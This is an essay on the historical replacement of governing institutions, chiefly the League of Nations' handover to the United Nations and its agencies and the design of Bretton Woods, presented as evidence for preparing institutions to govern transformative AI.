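# Replacing governing institutions before they collapse: the historical record and its bearing on transformative AI

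## What does it mean to replace an institution in time?

A governing institution is a lasting set of rules for some field, such as trade, currencies or the use of force between states, usually run by an organisation with staff and a budget. When an institution stops working, the governments that depend on it must repair it, replace it or do without. The best-known replacement came in 1945 and 1946, when the United Nations took the place of the League of Nations, which governments had founded after the First World War to prevent another war. Other examples are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which opened in 1947 after the monetary disorder of the 1930s; the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952; and the United States Constitution, which replaced the Articles of Confederation in 1789.

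In some of these cases people had drafted the new institution before they could use it. In others they began late, or finished a design that nobody adopted. This matters for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If today's institutions cannot govern it, a great deal may depend on whether governments can have replacements ready, and most of the evidence on whether they can comes from past replacements. But "ready in time" has more than one meaning, so the same case can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

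### Five ways an organisation can end

Political scientists distinguish the rules from the body that runs them. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) defines an international institution as a fairly stable set of connected rules, norms and practices for some domain. An intergovernmental organisation has at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, regular meetings and a budget. Governments can abolish the organisation and have another body run its rules. If the rules have no organisation, there is no body to dissolve, and they end when they stop affecting what states do.

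Where there is an organisation, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni distinguishes five ways it can end:

- Expiry: the founding treaty runs out. The treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community had a term of 50 years, and it lapsed on 23 July 2002, as European Sources Online's *EU marks birth from coal and steel* (2002) notes.
- Dissolution: the members agree to close the organisation, and its work stops. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, ended like this in 1991.
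- Succession: the members dissolve the organisation and a new one takes over some or all of its functions, as the United Nations did from the League.
- Merger or absorption: two organisations become one. Europe's launcher and space research organisations combined in 1975 to form the European Space Agency.
- Disuse, which lawyers call desuetude: the members stop using the organisation and never formally close it. The Conference of Independent African States faded away after governments founded the Organisation of African Unity in 1963.

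Dissolution and succession together make up more than half of the endings in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count. The categories are not sharply divided, though. A change of name is not a succession, so the Union of American Republics counts as the same body after it became the Organization of American States in 1948. Disuse needs an arbitrary cut-off, usually ten years without activity. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped meeting in 1994 and started again in 2012, so under that rule it would have been classed as defunct in 2004.

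Even the League is a disputed case. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) compares two standard datasets and finds that they classify a fifth of terminated organisations differently. One lists the League as replaced. The other, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's, lists it as dead, although the article introducing that dataset uses the League as its example of succession. The case is ambiguous because the UN Charter does not mention the League, but the League's members referred to the United Nations when they dissolved it. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that requiring a legal link between two treaties is too strict, so they also consider whether functions, structure, staff and property were transferred. This broader test suits questions of timing, because an institution's functions are what people lose when it fails.

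### Four dates

Most questions about the timing of a replacement can be answered with four dates: when people began to design the new institution, when the old one failed in practice, when the new one started work, and when the old one ended in law. The second and fourth are easy to confuse. An institution fails in practice when it stops doing its job, whether or not it still exists on paper. It ends in law when its members formally dissolve or replace it, or let its treaty lapse.

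The League of Nations' first purpose was to prevent another great war, so the natural date for its failure is September 1939, when war broke out. It did not legally end until more than six years later, on 19 April 1946, the day after its last Assembly closed. The historian Jane Mumby writes that after the invasion of western Europe in May 1940, the League's budgets dropped drastically and over 80 per cent of the Secretariat's officials left their posts. The League's economic staff moved from Geneva to Princeton and, according to Mumby, thrived there. By the Library of Congress's account, the League had ceased to exist "for all practical purposes" by the end of the war, though 43 countries were technically still members.

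Whether the United Nations was ready before the League collapsed depends on whether the collapse is dated to the League's legal end or to the outbreak of war. The Charter took effect on 24 October 1945, when, as UN Geneva points out, the League was still active. That was almost six months before the League's legal end, but six years after the war began. Even the earliest American work on the drafting, which the United Nations' *Preparatory Years* dates to an advisory committee of 27 December 1939, came nearly four months into the war.

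The date an institution legally ends is a poor measure of whether its replacement was ready, because members usually choose that date to suit the replacement. The League's last Assembly agreed that it could dissolve the League "since the new organization has now commenced to exercise its functions", according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. The governments behind the International Authority for the Ruhr, a post-war body that shared out coal and steel from Germany's main industrial region, similarly agreed that its founding agreement would end when the Coal and Steel Community opened a common market for coal (UK Foreign Office, *Termination of the Functions of the International Authority for the Ruhr*, 1952). Nearly every orderly replacement therefore arrives before the old institution legally ends, so passing that test is little evidence of preparation.

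Functional failure is more informative and much harder to date. For example, sources differ on when the government under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, ended. In the Supreme Court case *Owings v. Speed* (1820), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the old Congress had dissolved on 1 November 1788 "by the successive disappearance of its members", and had existed only "potentially" from then until 2 March 1789. Concordia University Irvine gives 3 March as its last official day and says it had lacked a quorum since October. By these dates, Congress stopped functioning about four months before it formally ended.

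But Congress had lacked essential powers for years. In the spring and summer of 1786, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Governing Beyond the Articles* (2025), it considered seven amendments to the Articles, including one that would have let it regulate trade and levy duties. Any amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. If a government that cannot raise its own revenue has already failed, the failure dates to 1786 or earlier, and the gap is nearly three years or more. The new government's starting date is also slightly uncertain. It opened on 4 March 1789, but too few members of Congress turned up for a quorum, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, government begins under our Constitution* (2024).

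### Overlap, gap, or a design that nobody uses

Comparing the dates gives three outcomes. The first is overlap, where the new institution starts work while the old one is still doing its job. The Ruhr Authority is the clearest case. Germans resented it and French leaders lost interest in it, but it was still operating when the Coal and Steel Community arrived, and governments transferred its functions in stages. Some lapsed as soon as the Community's treaty took effect on 23 July 1952. Others lasted until the High Authority, the Community's executive, took them up. *The beginnings of the ECSC*, from the CVCE research archive on European integration, dates the High Authority's first meeting to 10 August 1952. The last functions ended when the coal market opened, and the first duty-free trainload of German coal crossed into France on 10 February 1953.

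A gap is the time between an institution's functional failure and the day its replacement begins to work. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, which collected farm statistics for governments, effectively stopped operating in 1939. In 1943 governments set up an interim body in Washington, a temporary commission to work until the new institution's treaty took effect. They adopted the constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 1945, which makes the gap about six years. Dijkstra and colleagues extend it to 1951, when the FAO moved its headquarters to Rome. The old institute existed in law until 1946, so by their legal dates the two institutions again overlapped.

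Closing an institution without replacing it is not always a loss. Dijkstra and colleagues distinguish organisations that close because they serve their members badly from those that close because the problem they dealt with has gone. They put the Warsaw Pact and COMECON, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, in the second group. Neither needed a successor, so it would be odd to call the lack of one a failure of planning.

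A prepared design, meaning a plan worked out before the event that makes its adoption possible, can still go unused. The European Defence Community, a plan for a common European army with German units, had a complete treaty. *An Uncommon Community* (Dwan, 1996) traces it from the French proposal of October 1950 to the treaty's signature on 27 May 1952, and then to August 1954, when the French National Assembly failed to ratify it. The International Trade Organization had a charter, agreed at Havana in March 1948, but never opened. Both needed the consent of ratifiers, the legislatures or voters who must approve a new institution at home.

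The table sets out the main cases. Where a date is a matter of judgement, it gives the range.

| Case | Design work began | Old institution failed in practice | New one started work | Old one ended in law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of Confederation to US Constitution | 1787 | Between 1786 and November 1788 | 4 March 1789 | 2 or 3 March 1789 | Gap of months or years |
| League of Nations to United Nations | December 1939 | September 1939 (peace); May 1940 (most staff gone) | 24 October 1945 | 19 April 1946 | Gap in function, overlap in law |
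| International Institute of Agriculture to FAO | By 1943 | 1939 | 1945 | 1946 | Gap in function, overlap in law |
| Interwar monetary order to IMF | Early 1940s | 1930s | 1 March 1947 | No date: no organisation to dissolve | Gap of a decade or more |
| Ruhr Authority to Coal and Steel Community | April 1950 | No clear failure; support faded from 1949 | 10 August 1952 | 10 February 1953 | Overlap |
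| National armies to European Defence Community | October 1950 | Did not fail | Never | Not applicable | Design unused |
| Interwar trade arrangements to International Trade Organization | Mid-1940s | 1930s | Never; a provisional agreement of 1947 stood in | No date: no organisation to dissolve | Design unused |

In the IMF's row, the date that counts for measuring a gap is 1 March 1947, when the IMF says it began operations. It had formally come into existence on 27 December 1945, when 29 governments had signed its Articles. The failure of the older monetary order has no single date. An IMF (2004) timeline places the breakdown of trade in the 1930s and lists a partial repair in 1936, when France, Britain and the United States agreed to avoid competitive devaluations.

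Comparing the second and third columns shows that in no row did anyone clearly begin designing a replacement well before the old institution failed. The Coal and Steel Community comes closest, but the body it replaced was more unpopular than broken. The Constitution qualifies only if the Confederation's failure is given the latest possible date. The planners of the 1940s worked after the old institution had failed but before the Allied victory that made a new one possible.

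### The claim and its rival

Governments normally patch their institutions rather than replace them. The political scientist Robert Keohane, whom Eilstrup-Sangiovanni quotes, argued that institutions are "easier to maintain than to construct", because governments have already done the work of negotiating them and have adapted to their rules. Replacement usually takes a trigger, meaning a war, crash, defeat or scandal that makes leaders willing to act, and that willingness may not last. The limited time in which a large change is possible is often called a policy window.

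The claim to test is that designs prepared in advance determine what happens when a trigger comes. The argument is mostly that drafting and negotiating a charter takes years, while the opportunity to adopt one may be much shorter, so leaders will either use an existing plan or end up improvising.

Realism, the school of international relations that treats institutions as instruments of strong states, makes the rival claim that power and interests decide the outcome and plans matter little. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarises it, institutions reflect the interests of the powerful and change when power or those interests shift, sometimes after a lag. On this view, the victors of 1945 would have built something like the United Nations no matter who had been drafting plans since 1939. Even a good draft is a product of power, since strong governments can pay people to write one.

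Most of the famous successes don't show whether power or preparation mattered more. The World Bank credits the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which designed the Bank and the IMF, to years of planning, but also says that the initial American plans significantly influenced the final Articles. The strongest state had one of the best-prepared plans, so either power or preparation could explain the outcome. The useful cases are those where the more powerful party was not the better prepared one, such as when a strong government wants a new institution but has drafted nothing, or when others adopt a weaker party's plan.

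The European Defence Community is hard to reconcile with the first claim in its simple form, because one legislature stopped it after the design was finished and most Western countries had accepted it. The case fits the rival claim better, but only if we specify beforehand whose interests count. If we can call whichever interest prevailed the decisive one afterwards, no case could count against the claim. An intermediate position is that power determines whether governments replace an institution at all, and prepared designs determine what they replace it with. Early drafting would still be worthwhile on that view, though its benefit would be smaller.

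## How were the United Nations and its agencies ready when the League of Nations closed?

Governments designed the League of Nations at the Paris peace conference of 1919, and it opened in January 1920. In its founding treaty, the Covenant, members promised to take their disputes to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council before going to war, and to cut off trade with any member that broke the promise. But the Council usually needed a unanimous vote, and each government decided for itself whether to apply sanctions. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, members condemned the conquest and Japan left the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, they imposed sanctions that excluded oil and lifted them the next year.

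When the League closed, people still disagreed about whether its rules or its members had failed. Knowles and Laking (1946), in *The League of Nations Report of the New Zealand Delegates*, allowed that the Covenant might have been too weak to enforce peace. But they thought it had never had a fair trial, because most members, including the strongest, hesitated when the time came to use it. If they were right, better drafting alone would not have helped much, and the League's successor also had to be an institution that powerful states wanted to use.

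By 1940 the League could do almost nothing about war. Its Assembly adjourned in December 1939, the month the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland, and did not meet again until April 1946. Many governments stopped paying their contributions. Knowles and Laking report that at the end of 1945 members owed about 6.25 million Swiss francs for that year and more than 26 million for earlier years.

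A small staff continued the League's technical work. The Secretariat still collected economic statistics, tracked epidemics, monitored the drug trade and kept the signed originals of treaties, and a High Commissioner still looked after refugees. So the planners of the 1940s had to take over these services as well as replace a peacekeeping system that had stopped.

### Planning in Washington, 1937 to 1943

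O'Sullivan's *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order* describes an American attempt at repair before the war. In October 1937, Welles, the second-ranking official in the State Department, proposed that President Franklin Roosevelt invite diplomats from every country to the White House and ask them to agree on basic standards of international law, arms cuts and lower trade barriers. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, thought the plan unrealistic and insisted on consulting Britain. In January 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, asked for a postponement, and the plan died.

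Welles's plan was not a design for a new organisation, and O'Sullivan doubts that Germany would have taken any notice of it, but it is useful evidence about timing. Although the president was interested and the world order was visibly breaking down, Welles couldn't get even a conference. Two years later he was chairing committees on the shape of the peace.

On 12 September 1939, less than two weeks after the war began, two officers of the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy institute in New York, offered the State Department their help. The Council produced confidential studies for the department throughout the war. The department set up its own advisory committee that December. Leo Pasvolsky, an economist and Hull's special assistant, did much of the staff work.

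The head start was smaller than these dates suggest. O'Sullivan writes that after Germany overran western Europe in the spring of 1940, Welles and the planners suspended their broad discussions and limited themselves to the security of the Americas. It made little sense to draft a world organisation while a German victory looked likely. Sustained work on a new league began in 1941, and most of it came after the United States entered the war that December.

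Welles led that work. He wanted to replace the League with a world organisation built on smaller regional ones, with a strong military arm and international supervision for colonies on their way to independence. A Special Subcommittee on International Organization reviewed earlier attempts at cooperation, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Founding of the United Nations*.

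In August 1943, Welles resigned after rivals spread allegations about his private life, and Pasvolsky took over the drafting. The project continued without its leader, which suggests it helped to have committees and files as well as a visionary. The later drafts dropped Welles's regional scheme, put one council in charge, and let regional bodies use force only with the council's permission.

### From a promise to a charter

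The Americans could not adopt a world organisation on their own. On 30 October 1943, in Moscow, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China declared that they would set one up "at the earliest practicable date". Infoplease's *United Nations* calls this the first official statement that the League needed a replacement. Until the new system existed, the four governments would consult each other about joint action to keep the peace.

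The detailed bargaining began at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, on 21 August 1944. The Americans and British negotiated with the Soviet delegation until 28 September and then with the Chinese until 7 October, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to meet with China, which was. Their text gave the organisation a General Assembly of all members, a Security Council of eleven members, five of them permanent, a court and a secretariat. Members would also have to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, which the League's Covenant had not clearly required.

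The negotiators left some questions open, and the hardest was voting. The Soviet government wanted each permanent member to have a veto on everything of substance, including disputes in which that member was involved. The Americans drafted a compromise, and the U.S. State Department's *List of papers* shows Pasvolsky working through the unsettled points with the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, in January 1945. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the matter at Yalta in February:

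- On procedure, any seven of the eleven members could decide.
- On everything else, the seven had to include all five permanent members.
- A country involved in a dispute had to abstain when the Council considered how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council considered sanctions or force.

A permanent member therefore could not stop the Council from discussing a complaint against it, but it could block any action to enforce the peace against itself. This veto left a large gap in a system meant to prevent great-power war, although the great powers would not have joined without it.

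*Origin and Evolution*, the opening part of the United Nations' 1946–47 yearbook, gives the fullest account of what followed. The sponsors of the San Francisco conference invited only countries that had signed the wartime alliance's declaration and had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March 1945. Eleven governments, including Ecuador and Lebanon, joined the declaration between 7 February and that deadline. Fifty nations took part in the conference, which ran from 25 April to 26 June.

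The delegates worked from the Dumbarton Oaks text, and changing it took a two-thirds vote. Smaller states won a general right for the Assembly to discuss anything within the Charter's scope, and they raised the bodies for economic and social questions and for colonial trusteeship to the same formal rank as the Security Council. They won much less on security. A New Zealand amendment that would have committed all members to resist any aggression collectively had considerable support but fell short of two-thirds. Delegates also put 23 written questions about the veto to the sponsors. The sponsors answered with a joint statement, and the Yalta formula went into the Charter.

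This seems to support both explanations of institutional change. The strongest governments protected what they cared about most, as a realist would expect. But the prepared text also determined what the other delegations argued about for nine weeks, and most of its structure survived.

### Why the Senate said yes in 1945

In 1919 Woodrow Wilson, the American president, chaired the commission that wrote the Covenant. It first met on 3 February and had a complete draft on 14 February. The League's design had been in preparation for longer, since British and American officials had been writing drafts since 1918 and the commission worked from one of them. But Wilson had not prepared the Senate, which had to approve the treaty by two-thirds. Republicans controlled the Senate, and he took no senator to Paris. The Covenant was part of the peace treaty with Germany, so senators could not vote on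 them separately. Wilson also refused the reservations that Republicans wanted. In the last vote, in March 1920, the treaty with reservations won 49 to 35, seven votes short of two-thirds. Many of Wilson's own supporters voted against it at his urging.

Roosevelt's officials had watched this happen, and they sought support from both parties early, according to *How was the United Nations formed after World War Two*, a text from the State Department's historians. The Republican Party endorsed membership of a postwar organisation in September 1943, and both houses of Congress followed with large majorities. Hull briefed a group of senators from both parties on the plans in 1944, before Dumbarton Oaks. The delegation to San Francisco included Tom Connally, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on it. The government also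 distributed some 2.1 million educational publications through more than four hundred citizen groups. President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, delivered the Charter to the Senate by hand on 2 July, and the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July.

It is hard to say how much of that margin came from preparation. Public opinion had changed, and many Americans believed that staying out of the League had helped cause the war. The Charter was also easier to accept, because the United States could veto any enforcement action by the Security Council, whereas critics in 1919 had feared that the League could commit American troops without the consent of Congress. The timing was good too, since senators voted 32 days after the signing, while the war against Japan was still going on, and the Charter was not attached to a peace treaty. The comparison with Wilson shows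 that a design could reach the Senate on time and still fail there, but not that cultivating senators would have been enough if the country had not just been through a second war.

### The body that worked before the Charter did

The Charter could not take effect until all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, which happened on 24 October 1945, four months after the signing. So that preparations could start before then, the delegates at San Francisco signed a second agreement on the same day as the Charter, setting up a Preparatory Commission. This agreement took effect on signature, so no legislature could delay it. The Commission met the day after the signing. Its fourteen-member executive committee moved to London and began work in August under a British diplomat, Gladwyn Jebb.

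Ten subcommittees drafted rules of procedure, agendas, a plan for the Secretariat and proposals for dealing with the League. The rules of the new court required governments to receive invitations to nominate judges at least three months before the election, so the committee sent them early enough for the first Assembly to hold the vote. The League had published a register of treaties, and to avoid a gap in the record, the committee asked members to send new treaties to the United Nations from the day the Charter took effect.

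The first Assembly opened in London on 10 January 1946, according to the New Zealand Government's *The United Nations Report of the New Zealand Delegation* (1946). That is arguably a better starting date for the United Nations than 24 October 1945, because until January the organisation existed legally but had no Assembly, Council or Secretary-General.

The new organisation was less ready to keep the peace. The Charter expected governments to sign agreements making armed forces available to the Security Council. The Preparatory Commission put the question on the Council's first agenda, but no government concluded such an agreement. Engelsberg Ideas' *World order — improvised by design* argues more broadly that the United States improvised the order of the late 1940s. Wartime planners had expected the Soviet Union to take part in a worldwide system, but the result was an American-led alliance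 covering part of a divided world, with NATO, founded in 1949, at its centre.

On security, the improvisation argument seems right to me as a description of events, though "improvised" understates how much of the planned structure stayed in place. The Security Council met, the Assembly debated, and the Charter's rules on force remained the formal law. But if the function that had failed in 1939 was collective protection against aggression by a great power, the United Nations had a design for it in 1945 and never had the means to carry it out. The argument is much weaker for most of the work the League was still doing in 1945.

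### How the League shut itself down

The legal handover took place in two stages. On 12 February 1946 the UN General Assembly's *Transfer of Certain Functions, Activities and Assets of the League of Nations* set out cautious terms for what the United Nations would accept. The United Nations would keep the signed treaties and do the related clerical work. It would decide which of its bodies should take each technical function, then arrange for the work to continue. It would consider taking on political functions only if the parties to the relevant treaty asked, and it reserved the right to refuse any function. Its Economic and Social Council would provisionally continue the League's work on economics, epidemics and drugs, so that these services did not lapse while the new bodies decided which of them should take over.

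The League's members then met in Geneva from 8 to 18 April. Delegates from 34 nations voted to close the organisation, according to The Courier-Journal's *League of Nations dies, willing its assets to U.N* (1946). Knowles and Laking describe a sparsely attended business meeting. It went quickly because British officials had drafted resolutions on all the main items, and negotiators from the League and the United Nations had already agreed a "Common Plan" for the League's property. The Assembly appointed nine liquidators to pay the debts, discharge the staff and hand over the assets. The United Nations approved the transfer agreements in December, in *Transfer of the Assets of the League of Nations* (1946).

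### Agencies that opened one at a time

The planners began work on food, relief and aviation before there was a single world charter. The first body to open was the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which supplied liberated countries and cared for displaced people. Forty-four governments signed its founding agreement on 9 November 1943, and its council met the following day. UNRRA was meant to be temporary, and in the later 1940s it passed its remaining work to longer-lasting agencies.

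The permanent agencies could not start until enough states had ratified their treaties. Nearly all of them therefore had an interim body, which needed only the consent of governments to start.

| Organisation | Main design conference | Body that worked in the interim | Permanent organisation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Hot Springs, Virginia, May–June 1943 | Interim Commission, Washington | 16 October 1945 |
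| United Nations | Dumbarton Oaks, 1944; San Francisco, 1945 | Preparatory Commission, London | 24 October 1945 |
| UN Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) | London, November 1945, from plans that Allied ministers began in 1942 | Preparatory Commission | November 1946 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Chicago, November–December 1944 | Provisional organisation, from August 1945 | April 1947 |
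| World Health Organization (WHO) | New York, June–July 1946 | Interim Commission | April 1948 |

The interim bodies differed in how much they could do. The food commission mostly wrote a constitution, while the provisional aviation body operated for well over a year with its own council.

Governments also used various legal devices to move functions out of the old bodies, because a new organisation cannot abolish an old one that belongs to a different set of governments. In aviation, the Chicago convention required its parties to withdraw from the 1919 treaty that had created the International Commission for Air Navigation, which left the commission without members. In agriculture and health, the parties to the old treaties signed protocols that transferred functions to the new organisation.

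### Agriculture: a tainted predecessor

The International Institute of Agriculture, which went dormant in 1939, had been a substantial organisation, with about 135 staff in 1928. Its Italian patronage became a problem. King Victor Emmanuel III gave it a building and a budget, Mussolini later took an interest, and by the end it had links to Nazi Germany. Dijkstra and colleagues write that the institute's officials had no part in the negotiations when the Allies set up their interim commission in Washington in 1943.

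The FAO's constitution of 1945 does not mention the institute, although it lists very similar functions. The institute's members acknowledged the connection in 1946, when they signed a protocol that closed the institute and required it to pay its debts, dismiss its employees and send its library, archives and any remaining assets to the FAO.

The FAO's founders meant to put it in New York with the rest of the United Nations. A few years after the war Italy offered a building on generous terms, and in 1951 the FAO moved from Washington to Rome. Two-thirds of its staff refused to go, so the organisation lost most of its experienced people six years after it opened. Dijkstra and colleagues read the choice of Rome as putting symbolism ahead of efficiency. Italy's offer must also have appealed to the governments that paid the bills, so I would not attribute the choice entirely to the memory of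 the institute.

### Health: one day, two treaties

The International Office of Public Hygiene, which governments founded in 1907 and based in Paris, collected reports of epidemics and oversaw the quarantine rules against plague and cholera. The League had a separate health body, partly because the United States, which belonged to the Paris office but not to the League, had opposed a merger. During the war UNRRA took over some of the quarantine work. The planners of a single health organisation in 1946 therefore had to combine the duties of three bodies.

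The International Health Conference adopted the WHO's constitution on 22 July 1946. Like the FAO's, it does not mention the organization's predecessor. But on the same day the conference adopted a separate protocol under which the WHO would perform the duties of the Paris office, so the drafters could leave the old body out of the constitution without creating doubt about who would take over its work.

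The World Health Organization's constitution needed ratification by 26 members of the United Nations, which took until 7 April 1948. For more than twenty months, an Interim Commission of eighteen governments did the organization's work. It gathered epidemic reports and coordinated the international response when cholera broke out in Egypt in 1947. Had the founders given it only planning duties, as they more or less did in agriculture, no organization would have been able to coordinate that response, because three old bodies were closing and the new one did not yet legally exist. This was the best managed of the handovers described here, mostly because of the Interim Commission.

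### Refugees: a successor designed to be weak

The League's High Commissioner for Refugees was still in office when the League dissolved, and the last Assembly extended his term to the end of 1946. By then the refugee problem had become too large for his office. UNRRA was running camps for displaced people in Europe, and in 1946 governments agreed on a larger temporary body, the International Refugee Organization (IRO), for those who could not or would not go home. The IRO helped about 1.5 million people and employed nearly 2,900 international officials in 1949. It spent around $400 million in under five years, more than half of it from the United States.

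The Americans soon grew unhappy with the cost. As the Cold War set in, they were also reluctant to hand responsibilities to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union had influence. They could not prevent the General Assembly from creating the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) in December 1949, but they helped keep it small. Dijkstra and colleagues put its budget at $300,000. The IRO's budget had been $4.8 million for administration and about $151 million for operations. The first High Commissioner, Gerrit Jan van Heuven Goedhart, said that his office was not a successor to the IRO and "does not run camps or charter ships".

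The UNHCR began work in January 1951 and the IRO closed in 1952, so the two formally overlapped. The UNHCR received the IRO's case files, and the IRO paid to keep its Shanghai office open for another six months. But nobody replaced the IRO's capacity to move and house people. The IRO left most of the remaining refugees to host countries such as France, Germany, Austria and Italy, and the UNHCR soon had to start its own activities to help them. By 1953 the UNHCR had 99 officials, and it later grew into the large operational agency that the Americans had wanted to avoid.

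The replacement opened on time, but its most powerful backer had chosen that it should do much less than the body before it.

### Why the new bodies refused to be legal heirs

Dijkstra and colleagues, drawing on legal scholars, give several reasons why founding documents rarely name a predecessor. The new organization's members often differ from the old one's, which raises awkward questions about who owns the assets and owes the debts. Governments that want a fresh start may also prefer not to advertise a connection with a failed organization.

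These reasons applied to the League. The two strongest members of the United Nations were the United States, which had never joined the League, and the Soviet Union, which the League had expelled. The United Nations did not want to collect the League's unpaid contributions, compensate its staff or support its retired judges. Because it was not the League's legal successor, it could choose what to take on. It insisted on hiring former League officials on its own terms and declined to run their pension fund.

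About 200 League officials went to work for the United Nations. It also chose to take over the League's library, archives and Geneva headquarters, the Palais des Nations, which became its second seat. The governments valued the League's property at its original cost, a price that Knowles and Laking thought extremely favourable to the United Nations.

The United Nations and its agencies took over ideas from the League as well as staff, sometimes before the staff moved. League officials who had left Geneva for Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington helped to plan the postwar agencies. Lawyers from 44 countries revised the statute of the League-era court article by article for the new International Court of Justice. The San Francisco conference then created a legally new court, partly so that every member of the United Nations would belong to it automatically.

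When the League closed, the United Nations had no body ready to supervise the mandates, the former German and Ottoman territories whose government the League had overseen since the First World War. The United Nations planned a Trusteeship Council for this, but the Council could not exist until governments had placed territories under it. The Preparatory Commission considered a temporary committee to cover the interval. The Soviet, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav delegates said such a committee would violate the Charter, and the Commission instead urged governments to submit trusteeship agreements quickly.

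When the League closed, no body was ready to take over its supervision of the mandates. The governments administering them promised to respect the old terms in the meantime, and most soon made new arrangements. South Africa refused to place South West Africa, now Namibia, under UN trusteeship. The dispute over which of its obligations had survived the League went to the International Court of Justice several times and lasted for decades. An interim body or a legal succession clause might have prevented that dispute, though perhaps not South Africa's refusal.

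The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions, avoided these problems because it did not need replacing. Governments had created it alongside the League in 1919 and funded it through the League's budget, but it had its own constitution and governing body, on which employers and unions sat with governments. The United States had joined the ILO in 1934 without joining the League. The ILO moved most of its staff to Montreal during the war and adopted a new statement of its aims at Philadelphia in 1944. By 1946 it had a working staff, up-to-date aims and the strongest state as a member, and the main task left was to cut its ties to the League.

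The dissolution resolution preserved the ILO's legal standing, gave it full ownership of its Geneva building, and transferred the League's working capital fund and administrative tribunal to it. The League Assembly also asked the ILO to run the League's staff pension fund, which the United Nations had declined to do.

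## How was Bretton Woods designed, and did it work when it opened?

The planners of the postwar monetary system had no equivalent of the League to take over, because no organisation had run the gold standard. Under that system, which most large trading countries had used before 1914 and restored in the 1920s, each government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. When it collapsed between 1931 and 1933, governments let their currencies fall to make their exports cheaper and rationed foreign currency to hold down imports. Both measures pushed their troubles onto their trading partners.

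The planners had to decide who should help a country in deficit, meaning one that buys more abroad than it sells. Such a country can pay out of its reserves of gold and foreign currency for a while, but then it has to borrow, import less or devalue its currency. In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, a resort in New Hampshire, and agreed to create the IMF for this purpose, along with a companion bank for long-term loans that is now part of the World Bank. Politicians who want new global institutions often call for "a new Bretton Woods". The design was ready in time, but the main European currencies did not work as planned until almost twelve years after the IMF opened.

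### Trials in the 1930s

In the 1920s central bankers and private financiers tried to manage the gold standard among themselves. In 1930 they founded the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel to handle Germany's reparations payments, and it became a club where central bankers met. Kahler, in *The Bretton Woods Moment*, argues that governments led the rebuilding of the monetary system when it began later in the 1930s, starting with the Tripartite Agreement between the United States, Britain and France in 1936.

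That agreement was modest. In October 1936 the three treasuries added an arrangement for their stabilisation funds, which were pools of gold and currency for steadying exchange rates, to trade gold with one another. Private individuals could not take part, and the three currencies had no fixed rates, according to the United Press Association's *New Type of Gold Standard*. The agreement had no staff and no common pool of money, so it tested little more than whether treasuries could cooperate from day to day.

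The US Exchange Stabilization Fund was a better trial run for the IMF. Congress created it in 1934 with $2 billion of the profit the government made by reducing the dollar's weight in gold. In 1936 it began making short-term loans to Latin American governments, whose export earnings rose and fell with harvests and commodity prices. *International Policy Coordination for Development* (Helleiner, 2015) credits these loans to Harry Dexter White, an economist at the US Treasury. White's colleagues noticed that his first draft of the plan for the IMF made the same policy multilateral. *Legislative Basis*, a summary of the stabilisation fund's legal history, records that in 1945 Congress told the Treasury to pay $1.8 billion of the $2 billion to the IMF as part of the American subscription.

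White also led the drafting of an Inter-American Bank in 1939 and 1940. It would have made long-term development loans to Latin America and guaranteed private ones. Congress never approved it, but White copied both functions into his plan for the World Bank. The negotiations also showed him what New York's bankers would oppose. They hated a proposal to let the bank take deposits of money that had fled Latin America and lend it back to the country it came from, and White left that idea out of his later plans.

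### Keynes's plan: an overdraft for every country

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who was advising the Treasury, was the main author of the British plan. His first draft circulated there on 8 September 1941, according to the IMF (1996), and ministers received a fourth draft in February 1942. The version the British embassy sent to American officials later that year is in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1942*.

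Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union that would serve countries as a bank serves its customers. Each central bank would hold an account there in a new unit he named bancor. A country that sold more abroad than it bought would build up a credit, and one that bought more than it sold would run an overdraft. Bancor could move between accounts but never leave the system, so total credits would always equal total debits. The Union would therefore need no money to start with and could not run out.

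Each country's quota was the most it could overdraw. In the version published in 1943, Keynes suggested setting it at 75 percent of a country's average yearly exports and imports before the war. The rules for debtors became stricter as the overdraft grew:

- A country could not add more than a quarter of its quota to its overdraft in one year without permission.
- To go beyond half its quota, it might have to devalue, control outflows of capital or hand over some of its gold.
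- If it stayed above three-quarters, the Union's board could tell it to improve its position, and declare it in default if it had not done so within two years.

The most unusual part was that creditors had duties too. A country whose credit balance stayed above half its quota for a year had to discuss remedies with the board, such as cutting tariffs, raising the value of its currency or lending abroad, though it kept the final decision. Debtors and creditors also paid the same charge of 1 percent a year on any balance above a quarter of the quota, and a further 1 percent on the part above half. Keynes's reason was that a creditor who can stay passive leaves all the adjustment to the debtor, who is already the weaker of the two.

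Keynes doubted that governments would ever agree to a comprehensive scheme except in "a single act of creation", when victory gave them energy and a common purpose. He also wanted the United States and Britain to write the charter by themselves and then invite others to join, to avoid the "confused counsels of an international conference".

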